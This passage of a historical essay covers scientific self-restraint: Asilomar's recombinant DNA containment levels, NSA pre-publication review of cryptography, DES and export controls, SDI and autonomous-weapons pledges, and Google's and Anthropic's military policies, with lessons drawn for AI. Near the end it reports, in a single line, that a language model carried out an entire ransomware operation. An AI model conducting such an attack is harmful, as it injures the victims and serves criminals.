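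The Asilomar conference replaced the pause with a requirement that the strength of containment match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
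| Low | DNA from most cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | Animal viruses, and unidentified DNA from birds and mammals | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Organisms that could seriously harm people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste, rigorously tested weakened strains |

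Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued at the meeting for adding biological containment to physical containment such as walls and showers. Biological containment means using bacteria, plasmids and viruses that have been weakened so that they cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. Specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, worked late that night and had designed a safer version by morning. The participants agreed to give improved strains to anyone who wanted them.

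Researchers were still not allowed to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

The end of the pause made work harder for researchers on animal genes. The 1974 letter had only urged them to be careful. After Asilomar, anyone cloning unidentified pieces of mammal DNA needed a laboratory with moderate containment and a weakened host, and suitable hosts were still being developed.

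The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft as interim rules the day after the conference closed. In July 1976 the NIH published full guidelines, largely as its scientific advisers had recommended, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. From then on, restraint was mandatory for researchers with federal funding. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but Cook-Deegan found in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that privately funded researchers did so too.

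Berg and colleagues had called the grades provisional and asked for experiments to test them. Most of the evidence that followed was reassuring. Scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. European scientists put DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice fell ill. A participant told EMBO, the European molecular biology organisation, that the group concluded the NIH's approach was "just madness". Biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random animal gene would rarely function in *E. coli*.

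The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. The strict containment grades therefore lasted more than six times as long as the pause. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995 and that good high schools taught them.

### The race to make human insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from cattle and pigs. *A Scientific Race* (The Harvard Crimson, 1978) reported that bacteria carrying the human insulin gene could provide a nearly unlimited supply at a low price, and that scientists hoped this would also win public support for recombinant DNA. Three American groups led the race to make insulin this way, and the guidelines affected each of them differently.

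Axel Ullrich began with the rat gene in the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF. He used the plasmid pBR322, which the NIH committee had approved in January 1977 but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich had been in the country for six months and apparently did not know that approval and certification were separate steps. The team learned of the problem on 4 February but continued into March, when Ullrich confirmed that he had the gene. After Rutter consulted an NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that the NIH certified on 18 April, and the team announced its success on 23 May.

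Going by those dates, the breach delayed the group by less than three months. The delay did not improve safety, since Cook-Deegan notes that the replacement plasmid was technically inferior and less safe than pBR322, which the NIH certified in July. Critics later doubted that anyone could have repeated the experiment in the three weeks available. A federal judge in a patent case also questioned the findings of the official investigations.

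Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had also worked with rat insulin. Work on the human gene required a P4 laboratory, and there were very few, so the group took its equipment to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. Gilbert describes the visit in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*. The scientists changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and kept gas masks at hand in case the laboratory had to be sterilised. They worked there for a month, but the experiment failed. It might have failed at Harvard too, but there they could have found the mistake and tried again the next week.

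Boyer had founded Genentech in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, and in February 1977 he arranged for two chemists in southern California, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build the insulin gene from scratch. Biochemists already knew the order of the amino acids in insulin, so a chemist could work backwards to a DNA sequence that would encode it. The strictest rules existed because a fragment of natural human DNA might carry an unknown virus. Those rules did not apply to a synthetic gene, because it contained only what Itakura's team had put there.

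The company tested the method on somatostatin, a very small hormone, and announced the result in December 1977. Its bacteria made human insulin in August 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. Riggs later said the DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

Yi argues that without Asilomar somebody else might have won the race to make insulin with recombinant DNA. That seems right, but diabetics would not necessarily have had the insulin sooner. The rules held back two university teams and pushed a third towards a method that worked quickly, partly because insulin is small enough to synthesise. The same method would have been much harder for a large protein. Insulin became the first commercial health product of recombinant DNA. Johnson noted in *Science* that the work began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production, so the developers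 also had to win acceptance for growing the bacteria in bulk.

### Tumour viruses and animal genes

The tumour-virus researchers were the first to lose out. Mertz had the molecules in 1972 and might have been the first to clone a gene. She left the field instead, and Cohen and Boyer, whose plasmids raised fewer fears, became the legal inventors of the technique. Morrow chose frog DNA partly because it was less likely to cause alarm. He was not legally credited as an inventor either, though he was first author of the paper on the frog experiment.

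After Asilomar, work that joined animal viruses to plasmids could resume under moderate containment, generally with weakened hosts. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had wanted to wait until safe hosts existed. He was the only member of his panel to write a minority report, but the others came to agree with him in part. Scientists planning "shotgun" experiments, which clone random pieces of an animal's genome, were dismayed by the level of containment proposed for them. Stanley Falkow, a specialist in bacteria, complained that people who worked on microorganisms faced the harshest prohibitions.

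Some of the delay came from paperwork. In 1977 an environmental group found that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had openly called the dangers imaginary. His recombinant DNA grants stopped for five months while officials investigated. They concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

Historians have collected episodes like these but have not counted the lost projects. Any estimate would also have to allow for the ordinary difficulty of the research. Berg and Singer admit that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted in 1975, but they attribute the delay to experiments being harder than expected.

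### Compliance and public trust

Many scientists protested against the 1974 letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed the moratorium. Cook-Deegan also knows of no violation. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we know only that no breach came to light. But the field was small and gossipy, and rivals would have had good reason to report one.

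Compliance with the later guidelines was slightly worse, with two known violations. One was Ullrich's. The other was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He lost his department chairmanship and several grants. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists obeyed at first because they were worried, and later because they knew a scandal could shut down the whole field. It also helped that the pause was short. Cook-Deegan doubts scientists would have tolerated rules that were less flexible or scientifically suspect.

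The claim that Asilomar won public trust needs more qualification. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the dispute, describes about five years of recriminations after the conference. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills over several years. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. According to the magazine Distillations, he said it had been right at the time but he couldn't say what he would do if he had to decide again.

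None of the bills became law. Berg and Singer credit the scientists' openness for this and for the government's willingness to loosen its guidelines as knowledge improved. They may be right, though that openness had also started the alarm. They report that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. Most of those experiments took place under light rules or none, so the best explanation is a very small original danger rather than effective containment, though the signatories could hardly have known that in 1974.

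### Weapons, patents and who was in the room

David Baltimore, who opened the conference, told participants that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or military uses of the technique. Berg and Singer, replying to the charge that they neglected ethics, write that they left such questions out on purpose because time was short, safety was urgent, and applications to people were speculative. That is a reasonable answer about human engineering, which was far off, but it does not explain why military uses were left out.

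The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about the time of the Berg letter, it was building up Biopreparat, a secret weapons organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. A Soviet delegate told the Asilomar meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Some accounts say Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause. If so, the pause was universally observed only among laboratories that published their work.

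Defenders of the pause can fairly answer that it was meant to prevent accidents, and that no discussion in California would have stopped a secret state programme. That also limits the lessons of Asilomar for dual-use research in the narrow, military sense. It shows that scientists can agree to avoid a danger that threatens them too, but an army that wants a dangerous microbe doesn't have that motive.

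The other complaint is that the experts judged themselves. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field on their own. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss the letter. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but decided against it.

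They also had money at stake. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg knew, but most people at Asilomar did not. Cohen told critics that the university had initiated the application and that he would not profit personally. He later added that Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH rules to get a licence. The two men's safety concern could still have been sincere, since the letter restricted their own experiments too. But they should have disclosed the application at Asilomar, where the meeting was deciding how freely everyone could use the technique.

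The self-regulation was at least temporary. The NIH committee met in public and came to include consumer advocates and experts in law and ethics. Cook-Deegan credits these arrangements for much of the committee's later authority.

### The fiftieth anniversary and AI

Scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025, and this time the programme included biological weapons, AI and mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror-image molecules. Historians had also been revising the story of the 1975 meeting. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, points out that company representatives attended, and that there were hopes for products such as insulin as well as fears of creating new diseases. Scheffler (2025)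 argues that the events made the commercial biotechnology industry possible instead of hindering research. This is compatible with the delays at Harvard and UCSF, because an industry can gain from settled rules even if they delay its first researchers by a year or two.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare the moratorium to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. They date the moratorium to the Asilomar conference, which ended it. Both appeals were for a temporary halt, but their circumstances differ in important ways.

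Anyone who wanted to clone a gene in 1974 needed enzymes and plasmids from a handful of laboratories, and usually a government grant. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, by contrast, describe how researchers at Stanford cheaply reproduced a capable language model, and how the cost of adapting such models kept falling. Few organisations have the resources to train the largest models, so they could conceivably agree to a pact. But they are commercial rivals, more like the teams competing to clone the insulin gene in 1977 than the scientists who signed the 1974 call for a pause.

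Biologists could also identify a Type 2 experiment in advance from the source of the DNA. AI developers have no equally simple test, because a general-purpose model has both harmless and harmful uses, and its developers cannot foresee all the harmful ones.

Biological containment relies on weakened bacteria that die outside the laboratory. Openly shared software has no good counterpart, because a downloaded model runs as well on someone else's computer as on its developer's. Controlled access to a model is closer to physical containment, such as the air locks and showers.

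Finally, the NIH could relax its rules because K-12 stayed the same organism while scientists tested it. AI models change, so a developer who shows that this year's model is harmless has learned much less about next year's.

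## Cryptographers accept voluntary review, 1977 to 2000

Unlike the physicists and biologists who limited their own work, most academic cryptographers saw no danger in theirs. The pressure for restraint came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own. In 1981 a committee made up mainly of academics proposed that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

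### Why public-key cryptography mattered

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. An embassy could send the key by courier, but a bank could hardly do that for thousands of customers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each user has two keys and makes one public. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, and only the owner of the other key can read it.

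A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do this, now called RSA. The user picks two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$ with a second number, $a$. Knowing the primes, the user can calculate a private number $x$ such that $ax$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. The sender turns the message into a number $m$ and sends $c$:

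$$c = m^a \bmod n \qquad m = c^x \bmod n$$

The notation "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. With the primes 3 and 11, $n$ is 33, and $a = 3$ and $x = 7$ work. The message 4 becomes $4^3$ mod 33, which is 31, and $31^7$ mod 33 is 4 again. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can also find $x$. But nobody in the early 1980s could feasibly factor the product of two fifty-digit primes, as the mathematician Landau explained in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*.

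Businesses needed this because they were moving their records and payments onto computers and telephone lines that anyone could tap. Landau gives the example of the Soviet Union, which used intercepted calls to and from the US Department of Agriculture in making its record grain purchases of 1972 and 1973.

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. It also worried that a published discovery could shorten the life of its own equipment. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that some American encoding machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing others to last until 2030.

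### Warnings and secrecy orders

In a July 1977 letter, Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, that such publications might break the arms-export laws. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency disowned the letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative.

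The letter still led MIT's lawyers to advise the RSA team to stop mailing its paper, which 7,000 people had requested. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal but recommended that Hellman speak for two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at a symposium that October, because a tenured professor could better survive a long court case. The students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. Nobody prosecuted them, and MIT resumed its mailing.

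Hellman had earlier tried to avoid trouble by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not say, according to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute in Stanford's magazine. Researchers who aren't told which subjects are sensitive can't deliberately avoid them.

The next interventions were official. In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders within months, after public protests. In the Seattle case the NSA explained only that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

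The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said in a 1979 speech that the government had too little control over outside cryptography. He had a bill drafted to restrict research, but it had no chance in Congress. By 1980 the Justice Department had also concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to scientific publications, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in *Technology's Stories*. That left voluntary review. The academics agreed to it under pressure, because the NSA told them it might seek a law if they refused, though the agency had less power to compel them than it let on.

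### How the review worked

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Most of its nine members were mathematicians and computer scientists, and one was the NSA's general counsel. They had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was really needed, which was one reason they rejected compulsory review. They proposed a two-year trial that worked like this:

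1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and announced which topics it wanted to see.
2. An author sent a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time.
3. The agency replied promptly and explained any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who objected could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
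5. The author and the journal then made up their own minds, since neither had to accept the outcome.

In Breit's committee of 1940 physicists had judged other physicists' papers. Now the judge was the agency that wanted the secrecy.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein says everyone was satisfied with how those were resolved. Landau gives a total of 35, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Either way, the agency objected to about one paper in twenty. In 1989 it said it approved about 93% of papers. These rates cover only the papers that researchers chose to submit, and those who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, because the agency reviewed manuscripts while journals were already considering them.

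Advisers to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, called the scheme unnecessary and likely to damage the field. Early figures did not show such damage. Cryptology proposals to the NSF grew by 10%, the same as in the rest of theoretical computer science, though Landau thought two years was too short to judge. ACM (1994), the computer scientists' professional society, reported that the two-year trial was still running. Some authors had withheld work at the agency's request, but such requests were few, and ACM's panel found "no long-term chilling effects". The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) repeats this finding but cites the ACM report for it, so it is not independent evidence. Inman recalled that the system eventually "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

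Grants gave the government firmer control than voluntary review did. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over funding for Adleman's cryptographic work, and he feared that it would then classify his results. The NSF eventually funded the work under a contract that required him to let it review anything that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days before publishing. Even this control depended on recognising important work in advance. According to an internal NSA history, the grant proposal behind RSA was too general for the agency to have "spot[ted] the threat".

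### Davida's dissent

Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against its plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and that withholding results would distort the direction of the field. He expected voluntary review to become a step towards compulsory review. He also thought that the public's need for good encryption far outweighed the risk to the NSA, and that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

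His prediction about compulsory review was wrong, at least for papers, but his argument about the public's need has held up much better, and Inman came to accept it. Asked in 2014 what he would do differently, Inman said he would have wanted to know how soon the new systems could protect companies' information as well as the government's, and mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. He also said that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared.

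### IBM keeps an attack secret

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design that the NSA had helped to revise. Banks also used it widely. DES scrambled data using small lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM and the NSA kept the S-box design rules secret, and critics suspected a hidden weakness.

The secret design criteria made DES stronger. In about 1974, IBM's researchers discovered what is now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has a machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference changes through the cipher. Patterns that occur more often than chance would allow reveal parts of the key. IBM designed the S-boxes to resist this and, at the NSA's request, kept it secret because the method worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered the method and published it in 1990.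 Coppersmith, one of the designers, described the safeguards only in 1994, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Because of them, an attacker needs more than $10^{15}$ bytes of chosen text, about a million gigabytes.

The silence therefore protected DES users and preserved an American advantage in breaking other codes, but it put everyone else who designed ciphers during those 16 years at a disadvantage. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, note that the designers of later systems had relied on ad hoc arguments. IBM and the NSA made the decision as institutions, and IBM's researchers may or may not have agreed with it.

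The NSA's other contribution to DES, a shorter key, did weaken it. Declassified documents show that the agency asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. The times below assume an imaginary machine that tests a billion keys per second.

| Key length | Where it came up | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
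| 40 bits | Usual limit for exported software, early 1990s | 18 minutes |
| 48 bits | The NSA's request for DES | 3.3 days |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | The length before the NSA's request | 585 years |

### Merkle's paper gets out

By 1989 Merkle worked for Xerox in California, where he had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and Snefru, a function for detecting altered files. DES ran well on special chips but slowly in software. Merkle estimated that a cipher designed for software could be five to ten times faster and just as secure, which would bring encryption to people who couldn't afford the chips.

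Xerox showed Merkle's paper to government officials because it wanted an export licence for a program. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish the paper, but that they withheld it purely for business reasons. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. John Gilmore, a computer consultant who had received a copy from one of Merkle's reviewers, had heard that the agency threatened to stop buying from Xerox. In July 1989 he posted the whole text on Usenet, an early discussion network, and it went to more than 8,000 sites.

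Gilmore broke no law, and Xerox did not sue. Merkle had wanted to publish, according to *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), but he told the recipients that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done. The case is weak evidence about voluntary review, because the paper had reached the government through an export application, but it does show that a customer's displeasure can suppress a paper without any order.

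Publication let others test the designs. In February 1990 Merkle invited attacks in *$1,000 reward for breaking Snefru 2.0* (Merkle, 1990), and a later posting, *Break of 2-pass Snefru, reward for 4-pass Snefru*, announced that the weaker version had been broken. Biham and Shamir's method also worked against Khafre. In his paper Merkle had suggested that designers choose S-boxes at random by published rules, to end suspicions of a trap door. The advice was reasonable for someone who didn't know IBM's secret, but random S-boxes resist differential cryptanalysis much less well than those in DES.

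### From papers to programs

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary computer users public-key encryption. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this was illegal arms export, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Review before publication had not been designed for software like PGP, which anyone could use the day they downloaded it, without having to write a program first as a reader of Merkle's paper did.

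Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle along with its source code, the human-readable form of a program. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that the US Constitution protects source code as speech. An appeals court reached the same view in 2000 in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach foreign students about encryption. The Supreme Court never considered the question. By the time of the Junger ruling, the government had moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most controls on retail and openly shared encryption software in January 2000.

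The export rules did far more damage than voluntary review. Software with keys longer than 40 bits generally needed a munitions licence, so American companies sold weakened "export-grade" versions abroad. In written answers that Abernathy (1992) published in *The NSA Papers*, the NSA said it approved over 90% of the licence applications referred to it. Companies that had already weakened their products or given up on exporting would not have lowered that figure.

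Programmers also left the weakened modes in web software so that old and new versions could still connect. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controls the connection between a browser and a website can make both use export-grade keys and then break those keys. This weakness came from the export controls rather than from researchers' restraint, and it threatened Americans too, 15 years after most of the controls had gone.

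### What carries over to AI

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is much larger, and no single agency understands it as well as the NSA understood cryptography.

The ease of copying does carry over to AI. One unhappy reviewer and one Usenet posting were enough to defeat Xerox, and Hellman remarked that researchers would "give 100 talks" on a paper before submitting it anywhere. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) similarly argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, but spreading an existing AI model costs almost nothing. Review can therefore work only before the first release, while use-restricted licences apply once copies are already out.

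Defenders in both fields also need much of what attackers know, so broad rules can hurt them first. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added software for breaking into computers to its list. According to Happe and colleagues, this hindered researchers who shared security flaws across borders, and governments narrowed the wording after protests. But the good outcome of publishing ciphers is weak evidence for publishing attack tools, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, while an AI agent that breaks into computers can serve an attacker directly. Happe and colleagues expect such agents to favour attackers in the short term, and they report that in July 2026 a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation.

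The most useful warning from this history is probably that reviewers have interests of their own. The NSA wanted Americans to have secure systems but also wanted to read other people's messages, and in 1992 it was still denying that it had ever tried to weaken DES. Similarly, an AI company that reviews its own researchers' papers has a commercial lead to protect, and an intelligence agency may want to keep a newly found flaw for its own use. The cryptography study group proposed an appeal committee to address this problem, but government officials would have chosen all five members.

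## Researchers refuse military money and contracts, 1985 to 2026

Cryptographers in the 1980s continued their research but let a government agency read it before publication. A scientist can also refuse to work for the armed forces at all. In January 1947 *The Atlantic* published a letter from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, refusing to send one of his wartime papers to an engineer working on guided missiles. Wiener added that he did not expect to publish anything else that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

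Since an army can usually replace one person who refuses, later organisers tried to get whole departments, universities or professions to refuse together.

### The pledge against missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. By 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was offering money to universities. That summer physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University circulated a pledge not to seek or accept this money. Signers stated that no shield could be reliable enough to protect the population, and that SDI grants were more likely than other grants to bring secrecy onto campuses. The organisers also feared that Congress would take a famous university's participation as an endorsement.

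According to the organisers, about 6,500 scientists had signed by May 1986. They included more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

The most careful technical argument came from David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to defence work in general. In June 1985 he resigned from an SDI computing panel that paid $1,000 a day. In essays published that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the system's software. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and assume that it will behave similarly at the loads in between. The same assumption is unsafe for software, because one changed digit in the input can send a program down a completely different path. Programmers therefore find many serious errors only when a system is in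 real use, and then repair them. SDI's software would first be put to real use in a nuclear war, against missiles and decoys designed by the enemy, and the battle would be over before anyone could repair the software.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not Parnas's own, gives an idea of the difficulty. If a system has a 1% chance of failing in any one attack, its chance of passing $N$ independent full-scale tests is $0.99^N$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the testers need

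$$0.99^N \le 0.05, \quad \text{so } N \ge 299$$

The testers would have to run 299 realistic rehearsals of an all-out Soviet attack without a failure, and to start again after any important change to the program.

The panel that Parnas had left disagreed with him, reporting in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts. This only partly answers Parnas's objection. Small parts are easier to test, but they would still work together under attack for the first time in an actual war.

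The pledge doesn't seem to have slowed SDI research much. Most of SDI's budget went to defence companies and government laboratories, and its science office received more university proposals than it could fund. Physicists whose work SDI would never have supported also gave up nothing by signing. The pledge may have had more effect in Congress, which repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, though legislators had plenty of other reasons to do so. The pledge also did little harm to peaceful research, because it covered only SDI and signatories could still take any other grant, including a military one.

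### Universities that rule out military research

Some institutions have a civil clause, a rule that limits their research to civilian and peaceful purposes. The occupying powers imposed the first one in Germany. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), they banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin in 1946 because the university had helped to develop the V2 rocket. The university's senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have civil clauses, and most adopted them after long debates among staff and students.

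Even a civil clause adopted by vote binds the people who voted against it, so a professor who wants to work with the army has to comply or move. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy has pointed out that some clauses may violate the constitutional freedom of research, depending on their wording and legal status. In 2024, Bavaria passed a law that forbids civil clauses altogether and pushes universities to cooperate with the army. Germany also has separate institutes for military research, such as those of the Fraunhofer Society, so the clauses have probably affected where this research is done more than how much is done.

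The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, promised in 1950 never to take part in research for war. It repeated the promise in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Kyoto. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time. The council responded in March 2017 with a third statement, reaffirming the earlier two and objecting to the degree of government intervention in the new programme. It asked universities to review their researchers' proposals but did not forbid anyone to apply.

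The ministry's procurement agency publishes the number of proposals it receives each year:

| Year | Budget for new projects (billion yen, approximate) | Universities | Public institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 22 | 29 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 11 | 10 |
| 2017 | 11 | 22 | 27 | 55 |
| 2018 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 49 |

The largest fall in university proposals came in 2016, a year before the council's statement. Companies and public institutes also applied less that year, probably because the agency had funded only nine of the 109 proposals in the first round. In 2017 the budget grew about eighteenfold and company proposals rose from 10 to 55, but university proposals did not rise. The council's statement and the year of argument that preceded it probably held the universities back.

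The effect wore off. In 2022 the council's president told a government minister that dual-use research could no longer be neatly separated from other research. Universities submitted 44 proposals in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025.

Some of the research the universities gave up had civilian uses. In 2018 Hokkaido University withdrew from a project the agency was already funding to reduce the drag of water on ships' hulls. Reducing drag makes warships faster, but it also saves fuel on cargo ships.

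### Pledges on autonomous weapons

AI researchers have mostly objected to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack, rather than to military work in general. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They argued that such weapons would become cheap because they need no rare materials, and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. They also worried that the public would turn against AI as a whole. The signatories asked governments to act but made no commitments themselves.

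In the institute's pledge of July 2018, more than 2,400 individuals and about 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, promised neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The scope of the promise depends on how such weapons are defined. A programmer whose software finds targets for a drone has arguably kept it as long as a soldier has to launch the attack. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object to definitions that require full autonomy, because these leave out most of the AI weapons now in use. Some weapons can also switch modes, so the same drone may need a person's approval to attack on one mission but not on the next.

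In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened an AI research centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. On 4 April, 57 researchers from about 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST. They said they would not visit the university, host its staff or work with it until its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that the university had no intention of developing such weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity. The researchers ended the boycott on 9 April.

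The centre stayed open and continued with military research, so the boycotters won little beyond a public promise, which was roughly what they had asked for. But the threat had covered everyone at KAIST, including people in medicine or energy who had nothing to do with Hanwha. The boycott lasted five days, and one lasting five years would have hurt them badly.

### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

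From 2017 Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to find targets. When employees found out, thousands signed a petition against it and several resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles explicitly allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

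Amazon and Microsoft took over Maven's drone analysis from Google, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the system as deployed. The protest affected Google more than the Pentagon. In October 2018, Google also dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles.

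The policy weakened in stages. Google won a share of a $9 billion successor to that contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as The Next Web reports. Two senior executives, including DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The pledge had lasted less than seven years. Management had written it under pressure from staff but could remove it without consulting the Maven petition's signers.

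### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepted military work but made exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Management, rather than researchers, decided on the exceptions, though researchers at rival companies soon took them up.

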